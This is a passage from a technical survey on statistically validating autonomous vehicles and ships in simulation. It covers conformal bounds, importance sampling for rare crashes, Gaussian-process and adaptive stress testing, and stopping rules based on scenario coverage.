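Fan and colleagues warn that their guarantee is an average over scenarios and may not hold for any particular one. The ferry that fails only when the other vessel travels at between 4.6 and 4.7 m/s is an example. If all speeds from 2 to 6 m/s are equally common, 2.5% of encounters fall in that window. Suppose the surrogate predicts a comfortable pass inside the window but is almost perfect elsewhere. With 99 calibration runs, the bound is the fifth-largest error, so the window affects it only if at least five runs land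 there, which happens about one time in ten. Otherwise the bound is tiny, and the interval is wrong at every speed at which the ferry fails, even though it is right at almost all other speeds.

More calibration runs wouldn't help, because a 95% bound can miss 2.5% of encounters and still be valid. The tester could require a 99% bound instead, or calibrate separately in small boxes as Fan and colleagues do, but each box then needs its own runs.

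These methods can therefore show that something happens rarely, but not that it never happens. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about predicting where a system can go. A conformal region contains the next trajectory with the stated probability, but it can still leave out many of the places the system could reach.

### Runs chosen to find trouble

The ranking argument works only if the new scenario and the calibration runs come from the same distribution. Falsification and most of the Gaussian process methods choose runs for a purpose, such as finding low robustness, so those runs can't be used to calibrate the surrogate in the ordinary way.

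Calibrating on difficult scenarios can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a search has put 90 of the 99 calibration runs close to the ferry's lowest robustness. The surrogate is accurate there because the region has been sampled so heavily, and its errors are below 3 m. The other nine runs are random draws from the rest of the space, where the errors are all larger. The 95th smallest error, which sets the 95% interval, is then the middle one of those nine, and on average half of new encounters outside the cluster will exceed it. If 90% of real encounters lie outside the cluster, the interval contains the true value only 55% of the time.

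*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes how a surrogate can lose its independence from a fixed calibration set. This happens when a tester uses the set to choose which cases to run next, then trains the next surrogate on those cases. Calibrating on a separate random set that never influences the choice of runs restores the usual average guarantee for the surrogate at any one stage, though not for all stages at once.

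Li and colleagues start with 900 training runs and add 50 in each of ten rounds. Of each 50, 40 are random and ten are "extreme", chosen at scenarios where the network's prediction is especially high or low. The extreme runs are good training data, but λ has to come from other, purely random runs. The team mentions 3,000 runs for some situations, which would leave 1,600 for λ, just above the 1,582 required by their formula. However, they don't state in the published algorithm that those runs are kept out of training. This matters because a network can match its training runs closely while being wrong elsewhere.

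Checking the surrogate at many points isn't enough without random sampling. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) tests a surrogate at selected controller settings and outlines the region where it was accurate. The paper notes that untested settings inside the region may still fail the accuracy test, because the procedure gives no guarantee for them.

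### When real use differs from the calibration runs

Calibration runs can also come from the wrong distribution because traffic changes or the simulator is inaccurate. In the simplest case, only the frequency of scenarios changes. The ferry's developer may have drawn speeds evenly from 2 to 6 m/s, while on the real route speeds above 4 m/s are three times as common as lower ones. The developer can then give each fast run a weight of 1.5 and each slow run a weight of 0.5, and place the bound where the weighted share of errors reaches 95%, with a small allowance for the new scenario.

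*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that this guarantee is exact when the weights are known. It also requires the calibration runs to cover every kind of scenario that occurs in use. If they include no snow, for example, weighting cannot correct for its absence. In a simulator, the tester knows how often each scenario was drawn, so the uncertainty is in the operating distribution. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from a limited set of deployment data and applies them to robustness-based errors.

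If the system behaves differently in real use than in the simulator, the tester can set a limit on the difference and allow for the worst case within it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a monitor that predicts, partway through a run, whether the system will meet its requirement. The paper measures the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 3 percentage points, a bound that covers 98% of errors in the simulator covers at least 95% in real use. With 99 calibration runs, the tester would take the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the distance reaches 5 points, a 95% guarantee is impossible, however many simulations the tester runs.

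They tried the method on a simulated F-16 whose altitude readings became slightly noisier after calibration, and on a drone in a swarm of five. In both cases, the ordinary bound fell short of the 80% target, while the corrected one generally reached it.

The correction is discouragingly large, though. The drones' reference speed had changed only from 6 to 5.9, but the estimated distance between the two error distributions was 17.2 percentage points, out of a possible 20. A developer who wanted 95% coverage could not have used the method. The team also estimated that distance from 500 runs of the changed system, and a developer with that many runs could calibrate on them directly.

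Another approach adapts the calibration data to current conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a vehicle can observe something that explains the change in conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial calibration data for the observed density, and a worst-case correction accounts for the model's inaccuracy. In a simulator of moving crowds, the method achieved its guaranteed coverage under several kinds of change, while an earlier method with fixed calibration data led to more safety violations. The guarantee still depends on a bound on the generative model's error.

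Other researchers adjust the bound over time as errors come in. Rahaman and colleagues object that this controls only the long-run average, so it can't guarantee safety at a particular moment. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes methods for the harder problem in which earlier results influence which cases come next, as in an adaptive test campaign. These methods also reweight the calibration data, which requires knowing how each choice changed the distribution.

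A simpler option, for testers who can run the extra simulations, is to finish all adaptive searching and training, freeze the system, and then make a new set of random runs from the distribution expected in use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses this method for a controller that switches to a safe backup when it predicts danger. The final calculation uses only the number of fresh runs and how many of them failed.

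## Simulated highway driving: estimating the probability of rare crashes

Counting failures in fresh random runs gives a dependable estimate, but it takes far too long when crashes are very rare. If a simulated car crashes once in a million short stretches of highway, almost every random run ends without a crash. Researchers therefore make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent in the simulated traffic and then correct the estimate for the change.

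### Thirty crashes, thirty million runs

Suppose a tester wants to estimate the crash probability θ to within 30%, at 90% confidence. After *n* random runs with *k* crashes, the estimate is *k*/*n*, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. Dividing this distance by the estimate gives the *relative half-width*:

$$\frac{1.645}{\hat\theta}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}} \approx \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{k}}$$

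When crashes are rare, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of crashes seen. The relative half-width falls to 0.3 after about 30 crashes, which takes about 30 million runs if the crash probability θ is one in a million. At one second per run, a single processor would need almost a year.

The usual stopping rule is to continue until the relative half-width drops below a chosen threshold, such as 0.3. This requires repeated checks of the results, which caused serious problems in the certification tests described earlier but do little harm here. In plain simulation, a threshold of 0.3 amounts to stopping at the 31st crash, and the resulting interval still contains the true value about 90% of the time.

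### Making danger more frequent

*Importance sampling* draws scenarios from a distribution *q* in which dangerous events are common, and gives each run a weight to correct for this. It rests on multiplying and dividing by *q* in the definition of the violation probability:

$$\theta = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The second integral is the average result of runs drawn from *q*, if each crash counts as *Op*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1.

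For example, suppose the car in front brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. Its crash probability is one in a million. If the tester makes the car in front brake hard in half of all runs, each hard-braking run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 6,000 runs, about 3,000 have hard braking and about 30 of those end in a crash. With 30 crashes, the estimate is 30 × 0.0002/6,000, or one in a million, with a relative half-width of 0.3. Without the extra hard braking, the tester would need 5,000 times as many runs, or 30 million, to reach the same precision.

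Betschinske and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics could supply the missing conversion from difficult test routes back to normal driving.

Each run of real traffic involves many decisions, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a tester alters too many decisions, the weights vary widely. Suppose eight vehicles each have a 1% chance of a dangerous move at each of 130 time steps, and the tester doubles that chance to 2%. For estimating an ordinary average, about 200 of these reweighted runs are as informative as one run with the original probabilities.

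Because the weights differ, the tester can no longer calculate the precision from the number of crashes. The relative half-width becomes 1.645*s*/(θ̂√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted results, counting each run without a crash as zero. Both *s* and θ̂ come from the same runs, so neither reflects large-weight runs that have not yet occurred.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

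The best-known application to driving is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The main test put a simulated self-driving car on 400 m of two-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, the simulation selected one of 33 manoeuvres at random for each surrounding vehicle: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The probabilities came from two large collections of human driving data at the University of Michigan.

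At each moment, a formula estimates which vehicle in the modified traffic could most easily cause a crash, and by which manoeuvre. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes the manoeuvre. All other vehicles drive normally, which limits how much the weights vary.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to a reward. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty grows with the run's weight. This discourages the network from creating traffic in which crashes are rare but carry huge weights, because such crashes make the estimate imprecise. Most moments of driving have no bearing on a crash, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data, cutting 99.8% of time steps in the main test. They call this "dense" learning. In a related task, reinforcement learning without this step learned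 nothing.

The reward has a loophole, because traffic that never causes a crash gets a perfect score. When the network learned from runs it had generated itself, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They stopped testing when the relative half-width reached 0.3. These are the numbers of runs required:

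| Simulated road | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |

The counts don't include the simulations used to train the traffic. But a developer can reuse the trained traffic to test several cars, since it also made testing a second driving model about a thousand times faster than plain simulation, without retraining.

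On the two-lane road, the car crashed in about one in 310 runs with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. If all crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough. The test needed ten times as many because the weights differed so much.

Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million plain runs, and the results agreed. The check was unusually large, but those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the reference value is uncertain by about 27%. If the trained traffic had missed a type of crash that accounted for 15% of the total, comparing overall rates could easily have failed to show it.

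They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. Reaching the threshold took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than plain simulation would need. The team had replaced the traffic model with a simpler one to make the experiment manageable, so this speed-up isn't comparable with those in the table. Reaching the threshold in 156 runs also requires a crash in at least 16% of them.

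### From the highway to the city

Feng's study stated that no highly automated vehicle was commercially available at the time. By early 2026, Waymo was offering rides to the public in ten American cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This paper, which shares several authors with Feng's study, proposes that independent organisations use importance sampling to measure crash rates before a car's large-scale release.

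*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to a newer version of Autoware. The car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and three roundabouts, which took 936 hours of computing. The estimated crash rate was three per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in the area. The paper reports the size of the campaign but no precision threshold for ending it.

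Importance sampling isn't essential for a car this unsafe, because plain simulation would produce thirty crashes in about 10,000 miles. The method becomes valuable for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 10 million miles to produce as many.

The laps also revealed faults. For example, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, the car recalculated its path and got stuck. The Autoware developers fixed this fault after the team reported it.

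The town's traffic is dangerous in a way that depends on a model of human driving. To decide which manoeuvres to make more frequent, Liu and colleagues estimate how likely each one would be to cause a crash if a human were driving the tested car. This is sensible for a tester who can't see inside the software, but a self-driving car can fail where a human wouldn't. A manoeuvre that the human model always handles safely gets no increase in frequency, so crashes that follow from it remain as rare as in normal traffic. (The estimate also inherits any error in the traffic model itself.)

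### A way of crashing that the sampler misses

Suppose the tested car in the earlier example has a second weakness. In one run out of 10,000, a vehicle cuts in sharply, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those runs. Hard braking and cut-ins never occur in the same run. The true crash probability is now three in a million, and cut-ins account for two thirds of it.

The tester doesn't know about the second weakness, so still makes only hard braking more frequent. Half of the runs contain hard braking and the other half are normal traffic, so a cut-in crash occurs about once in a million runs. After 6,000 runs, the relative half-width is 0.3 and the campaign stops. In 99.4% of such campaigns, no cut-in crash occurs, and the tester reports a crash probability of about one in a million, a third of the true value.

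More runs make the false result look better:

| Runs | Relative half-width if no cut-in crash has occurred | Chance that none has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 30% | 99.4% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 37% |

Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that the average estimate over many campaigns is correct. In the other 0.6% of campaigns with 6,000 runs, a cut-in crash occurs with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly one in 3,000. These large overestimates balance all the underestimates, but a tester who runs only one campaign will very likely get an underestimate.

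A sampler that made hard braking, cut-ins and normal traffic equally common would need only about 3,000 runs to estimate the full crash probability of three in a million, but testers would first have to know that cut-ins matter. The 3,000 normal runs in the first campaign can't rule out crashes from cut-ins. By the fixed-length formula, those runs only show that the probability of other crashes is below about 0.1%, and this bound is a thousand times the reported figure.

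Feng and colleagues state that for the estimate to be unbiased, *q* must be above zero for every scenario in which a crash can occur. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this condition guarantees little in practice. Its theorem concerns a single disturbance with a standard normal distribution, and a system that fails when the disturbance is large in either direction. Suppose the system fails above 5 or below −4.5. If the tester samples from a normal distribution centred on 5, the condition holds, because a normal distribution is positive everywhere. But the chance of drawing a value below −4.5 is about 10⁻²¹ per run, so in practice the estimate settles at a value 13 times too low, and the measured error does not reflect the shortfall.

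Arief and colleagues found the same problem when they tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. Their artificial example had two separate failure regions and a known answer. With a single normal distribution, the method found only one region and its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. It performed well with a mixture of two normal distributions.

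Recent work still faces this problem. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a sampler that rarely draws extreme values misses one of three failure regions. The paper proposes a distribution with heavier tails, which produces unusual scenarios more often and so is more likely to reach the missed region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that two existing methods gave biased estimates, and that the bias tended to grow with fewer samples and rarer failures. Its own method was essentially unbiased in most cases. Such methods are less likely to miss a failure region, but a tester facing an unknown system can't tell from a narrow confidence interval whether one was missed.

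### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues respond by estimating a number that should be too high. Their method has two stages:

1. Use any search or sampling method to collect runs with and without crashes. Train a neural network to separate the two, then adjust its threshold until the region it calls safe is small enough to be justified by the runs that passed. Count everything else as a crash.
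2. Find the most likely points in the different parts of that crash region, and run importance sampling with a normal distribution centred on each. Estimate the probability of the whole region.

The second stage uses the network's labels, so it needs no further simulations of the car. If the labelled region contains every real crash, the region's probability is an upper bound on the crash probability. The certificate limits the chance that sampling error puts the estimate more than a chosen fraction below the true value. A poor network raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

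The adjustment in the first stage requires an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if one scenario causes a crash, any scenario at least as extreme in every parameter must cause one too. For example, if a car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, it must also avoid one when the braking is gentler and shorter. Each run that passes therefore shows that a box of milder scenarios is also safe.

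The ferry that fails only when the other vessel travels at 4.6 to 4.7 m/s violates this assumption. If speed is the only parameter, the method would count all speeds below 6 m/s as safe after one successful run at 6 m/s, including the speeds at which the ferry fails. The method replaces the assumption that the sampler has found every type of crash with an assumption about the shape of the crash region. Engineers can at least examine the second assumption for a particular system, and a single safe run that is more extreme than a known crash disproves it.

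Arief and colleagues applied the method to a car following a vehicle whose acceleration changed randomly every four seconds for a minute. Plain simulation found no crashes in 10,000 runs. Some standard methods gave stable estimates that were probably too low, since other estimates without a certificate were higher. For a crash probability around 10⁻⁸, they calculate that their method needs about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to reach a relative error of 1%, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The 1% is the sampling error of the bound, not its distance from the true probability. They describe this example as only close to monotone, so the certificate doesn't strictly apply to it.

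### Guiding the runs with a Gaussian process

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process to find the failure regions. The system only has to report pass or fail, and the surrogate turns these results into a predicted probability of failure for each scenario. In every round, three rules each choose one new run:

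- **Exploration** chooses a scenario where the surrogate is uncertain.
- **Boundary refinement** chooses one near the predicted border between passing and failing.
- **Failure sampling** draws a likely scenario from the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

The first two rules initially favour scenarios that are common in real use, then gradually spread over the whole space. Moss and colleagues tested combinations of the rules on a problem with two separate failure regions, with 90 runs each time:

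| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling alone found the most failures but gave a poor estimate. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as all three rules together, though it found far fewer failures. A high failure count therefore does not reliably show that the method has found every important region.

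The final estimate takes one of two forms, depending on whether the same scenario always gives the same result. For such a deterministic system, the formula is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i Op(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i Op(x_i)}$$

where the sum covers a fine grid of 250,000 scenarios and *ĝ*(*x*) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure. The weighting by *Op* makes this a probability of failure in use, unlike the violation volume calculated for the F-16. The real runs enter only by shaping the surrogate. With so many grid points the sampling error practically vanishes, and the error that remains comes from wrong predictions. No confidence interval accounts for these.

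For a system with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues use the real results instead:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,I_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *I*ⱼ is 1 if run *j* actually failed, and *w*ⱼ is its importance weight. The surrogate chooses the runs and determines their weights, but its errors don't change whether a run counts as a failure. They can still steer runs away from an undiscovered failure region, and then the interval has the same weakness as in the cut-in example. In one test, the true failure probability was about 0.04%, but 9% of the guided runs failed, so the estimate became steady sooner than it did with plain simulation.

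The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The two parameters were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. After 999 simulated images, including 571 in which the network missed the runway, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The estimate had settled after just over 400 images. Plain simulation would need about 5,200 images to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. The saving is much smaller than for highway crashes because these failures aren't very rare.

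The 0.58% estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions, so it could be stable and still be wrong. A tester could check it with 1,000 new random images. If six failed, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 1.3%, so the tester could detect a large error but not a small one. Xwing, the aviation company that funded the work, was using the method to supplement evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft.

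### The most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing, which the Trondheim ferry study used, has a narrower aim than importance sampling. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, describe it as a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances, such as errors in sensor readings, that ends in a failure. If a run ends without a failure, the algorithm that chooses the disturbances receives a penalty that increases with how far the car stayed from a collision.

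Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulator, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. No collisions occurred in 2,000 plain runs, which puts the collision probability below 0.15% at 95% confidence. With adaptive stress testing, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision.

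As in the ship studies, the 94.6% isn't a crash probability, and converting it into one would require extremely small weights. Warner and colleagues compared the method with a diffusion model, which they retrained repeatedly on the most dangerous 30% of its own runs. The diffusion model caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but its noise sequences were typically about 10⁵⁹⁹ times more likely, judging by the reported average log-probabilities. This comparison is rough because the log-probability totals cover only the time up to each collision.

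Adaptive stress testing also tended to settle on one pattern of noise, while the diffusion model found a wider variety. This is the same problem as the missed cut-ins, but it does less harm in a search for faults, where the developer makes no claim about the failures that remain. Finding a collision cost about 2 cents of computing with adaptive stress testing, compared with 52 cents with the diffusion model. The diffusion model found nine collisions in its 300 test runs. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

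## Scenario-based testing of cars: stopping when new runs reveal nothing new

Importance sampling can miss a type of crash that testers never thought of. Another approach is to keep a catalogue of traffic situations, such as cut-ins, lane changes and emergency braking, and test the car in each. Testers can then stop when the runs have covered the whole catalogue, or when new data stop adding to it.

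*Coverage* is the share of the catalogue that the tests include. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three yes-or-no features of a driving situation define 2³ = 8 classes, so a set of recordings that contains only one class has 12.5% coverage. The number of classes doubles with each new feature, so 20 features give more than a million, minus impossible combinations such as overtaking on a one-lane road.

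### Has every type of scenario turned up?

Covering every scenario type in a catalogue means little if the catalogue leaves out part of real traffic. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the search for missing types as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers a child has to buy to complete an album. Each recorded traffic situation corresponds to a sticker, and each scenario type to a player.

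The inputs are the known scenario types and the frequency *p*ⱼ of each in recorded driving. The average number of samples needed to see all *N* types is

$$E(X) = \int_0^{\infty}\Big(1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}\big(1-e^{-p_j x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

The product is approximately the probability that *x* samples include every type. Hauer and colleagues simulate the collection many times to find the number of samples that makes this probability 95% or 99%.

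The known types are already in the data, so the tester adds one hypothetical undiscovered type and chooses its frequency, *p*_new. The model scales down the other frequencies to compensate. Data collection can stop if the recordings contain more samples than the model requires and no new type has appeared.

In their worked example, an invented highway catalogue has 45 types and 50,000 samples. With *p*_new at 0.01% and a probability of 99%, the model requires 46,561 samples, so the catalogue counts as complete. With *p*_new at 0.001%, the model requires 512,982 samples, so collection must continue.

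When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known types, the known types hardly affect the answer. The model then reduces to the zero-failure formula, with "a new type appears" replacing "the car violates the requirement". That formula gives 46,050 samples for the first case and 460,515 for the second. The simulated figure for the second case is about 11% too high, probably because of a numerical error, since the team's two city catalogues give about 460,000.

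Hauer and colleagues conclude that "with a probability of 99%" no undiscovered type of that frequency exists. But the 99% is a confidence level, not the probability that no such type exists, and it applies to a single type. If real traffic has ten types that each occur in 0.01% of situations, 50,000 samples have a 6.5% chance of missing at least one.

The model also assumes that samples are independent. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Their criterion covers only whether the catalogue is complete, and they leave open how many runs each scenario type needs.

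### The number of categories

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides traffic into types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the model to drone recordings of German highways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second situations into 64, 128 or 253 categories. These are the numbers of samples required at 95% confidence:

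| Categories | New type at 0.1% | New type at 0.01% | New type at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a new type at 0.1%, the recordings are complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The difference probably comes from categories that contain only one of the 9,841 situations. Such a category has an estimated frequency of about 0.01%, so finding it again with 95% probability takes about 29,500 samples.

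This result is compatible with the Munich team's finding that the number of types doesn't matter, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two contradict each other. The Munich finding applies when the new type is rarer than all the known ones. In the last column, where this is true, the number of types again makes almost no difference.

The recordings also poorly reflect how often cars change lanes in real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced them to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cases of staying in lane.

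A developer who wants to finish early therefore has a reason to use few, broad categories. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that a catalogue containing only "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" can reach full coverage. The opposite mistake is to count trivial variations as new. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only 4 were distinct, while the other 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive.

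### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number of species caught exactly once, *f*₁, in a sample of *n* animals. The estimated probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can set aside one animal and check whether its species appears among the others. If it doesn't, that animal would have been a discovery had it come last. The share of such animals is *f*₁/*n*.

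In *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, Celin (2019) applied estimators of this kind to driving data from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Celin divided the road around the car into twelve cells and treated each pattern of occupied cells as a "species". With up to six neighbouring vehicles, 2,510 patterns are possible. The 23,412 observations contained 616 different patterns, 163 of which occurred only once.

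The recordings therefore contain only a quarter of the possible patterns, but the estimated chance that the next observation shows a new one is 163/23,412, or 0.7%. Coverage measured by the number of patterns can differ greatly from coverage measured by their frequency, and only the second relates to how often a car would meet something new.

Estimating the total number of patterns is much harder. Three estimators gave 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494, which would put the data between 14% and 52% complete. When Celin considered only patterns with up to three vehicles, the estimates ranged from 295 to 307, close to the true total of 299. But the data already contained 294 of those patterns, so a tester would have had little need for an estimate.

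The 0.7% also applies only to the recorded conditions. Twenty people drove a fixed 46 km route in daylight and dry weather, so the data give no information about driving in snow. In addition, successive observations from the same drive are not independent.

In software testing, the same estimate can give an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered error. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. If no error has appeared so far, an input that triggers one must belong to an undiscovered species, so the chance of an error is at most the chance of a new species. This limit holds only if inputs of the same species either all fail or all pass. Traffic categories don't meet that condition. The ferry that fails when another vessel travels at 4.6 to 4.7 m/s could pass hundreds of runs in the category "vessel approaching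 from the right" and then fail in a later one.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It estimates the probability of meeting a situation for which the data contain too few examples, or none. The tester still has to decide how many examples are enough.

### WM-Cov: a joint stopping rule for generated traffic

A world model is a simulator that has learned from data how traffic or camera images change over time and that reacts to the tested car's actions. It can generate endless new situations, but some are useless. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene without pedestrians, or the car may stop because part of the generated road is missing.

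Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a method for deciding which of these runs count and when to stop. They distinguish between the conditions a tester requested, those the simulator produced, and those that produced valid evidence. A run is not valid if the failure is an artefact of the simulator, and repeated failures of the same kind count only once towards variety. The campaign may stop when three quantities are small:

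$$\Delta C_{valid}(n,w)<\epsilon_c,\qquad \Delta F_{valid}(n,w)<\epsilon_f,\qquad \text{width}\big(\hat p_{fail}(n)\big)<\epsilon_p$$

Before testing stops, three quantities must be below their limits: the growth in valid coverage over the last *w* runs, the number of new failure modes in those runs, and the width of the interval around the estimated failure rate. The share of artefacts must also be below a limit, and no required condition may still be missing. The tester chooses *w* and all the limits.

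The experiments show why checking for validity matters. In a pool of 1,219 recorded events from a traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts. Cui and colleagues then selected 100 events in several ways:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

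The zero in the last row shows only that the selection works when the labels are right, because WM-Cov penalises a score that is already high for events labelled as artefacts. To check the labels, the team reviewed 141 runs. The reviewers recognised artefacts perfectly, but exact agreement across all the categories was only 41%, mainly because the reviewers disagreed about what counted as a duplicate. This is a serious weakness in a rule that stops when no new failure modes appear, because somebody has to decide which failure modes are new.

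The team also tried the method on DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, with two driving programs. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. The 7.5-second runs were incomplete more often than the 5-second runs. With one program, all 15 of the longer runs in ordinary cloudy weather lacked any response from the driving software. A tester who counted requested runs would have recorded those conditions as covered.

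Cui and colleagues demonstrated stopping on an artificial pool of runs. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs without selecting any artefacts. Choosing runs for coverage alone took 109 runs and included some invalid ones, but reached higher final coverage.

### Does the joint rule have a confidence level?

WM-Cov has no confidence guarantee as it stands. A tester could derive one from a long series of runs that reveals no new failure modes, but only if the runs are independent. If new failure modes would appear in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in the next 300 is at most 5%. This calculation applies to 300 runs chosen in advance, whereas WM-Cov repeatedly checks the most recent window.

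Suppose 20 undiscovered failure modes each occur in 0.1% of runs, and a testing campaign ends after 300 consecutive runs without a new one. Each discovery restarts the count, which creates another chance to stop too soon. In about 17% of campaigns, testing ends while the next run still has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new failure mode. This is the optional stopping problem again, with a stopping rule based on new discoveries instead of a pass rate.

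The interval around the failure rate doesn't solve the problem, because WM-Cov deliberately selects risky and unusual runs. In the simulator pool, 43% of valid events were failures, compared with 99 of the 100 that WM-Cov selected. An interval calculated from the selected events would be narrow and badly wrong. The 43% isn't a failure rate for driving either, since the pool contained only dangerous-looking events. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the demonstration that stopped at 66 runs did not use the interval condition.

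The rule also sets no upper limit on the failure rate, so a car that fails half its runs in familiar ways could satisfy all three conditions. A tester can use the conditions to judge when further runs of the same kind would add little, which helps in planning a budget, but needs a separate test to decide whether to accept the car. Cui and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't show that the testing was sufficient for safety.

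### Full coverage and the remaining risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that even a complete catalogue leaves the remaining risk unknown. Suppose a tester runs one scenario from each of ten equally common types, and the car passes all ten. Coverage is 100%, but a car that fails a quarter of all scenarios in every type would still pass all ten 5.6% of the time.

A tester can still use such a catalogue to calculate the violation probability θ, their "probability of failure per scenario". If the catalogue divides traffic into *n* types, then

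$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\,Op_i$$

where *Op*ᵢ is the share of real traffic that belongs to type *i*, and θᵢ is the probability of failure within that type. The tester therefore needs the frequency of each type and has to account for any search algorithm that chose the runs within it.

### Targeted or random testing?

Testers often choose scenarios to find faults, which developers then repair. To compare this approach with random testing, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). The model measures a testing method by how reliable the software is after testing and repair.

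In the simplest case, the car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability *q* per random scenario. If testing reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely without introducing another. After *t* random runs, the average remaining probability of failure is

$$E[\theta_{random}] = q(1-q)^t$$

Targeted testing makes *t*ᵢ runs in each type, and each of those runs reveals the fault with probability *d*ᵢ. The average is then

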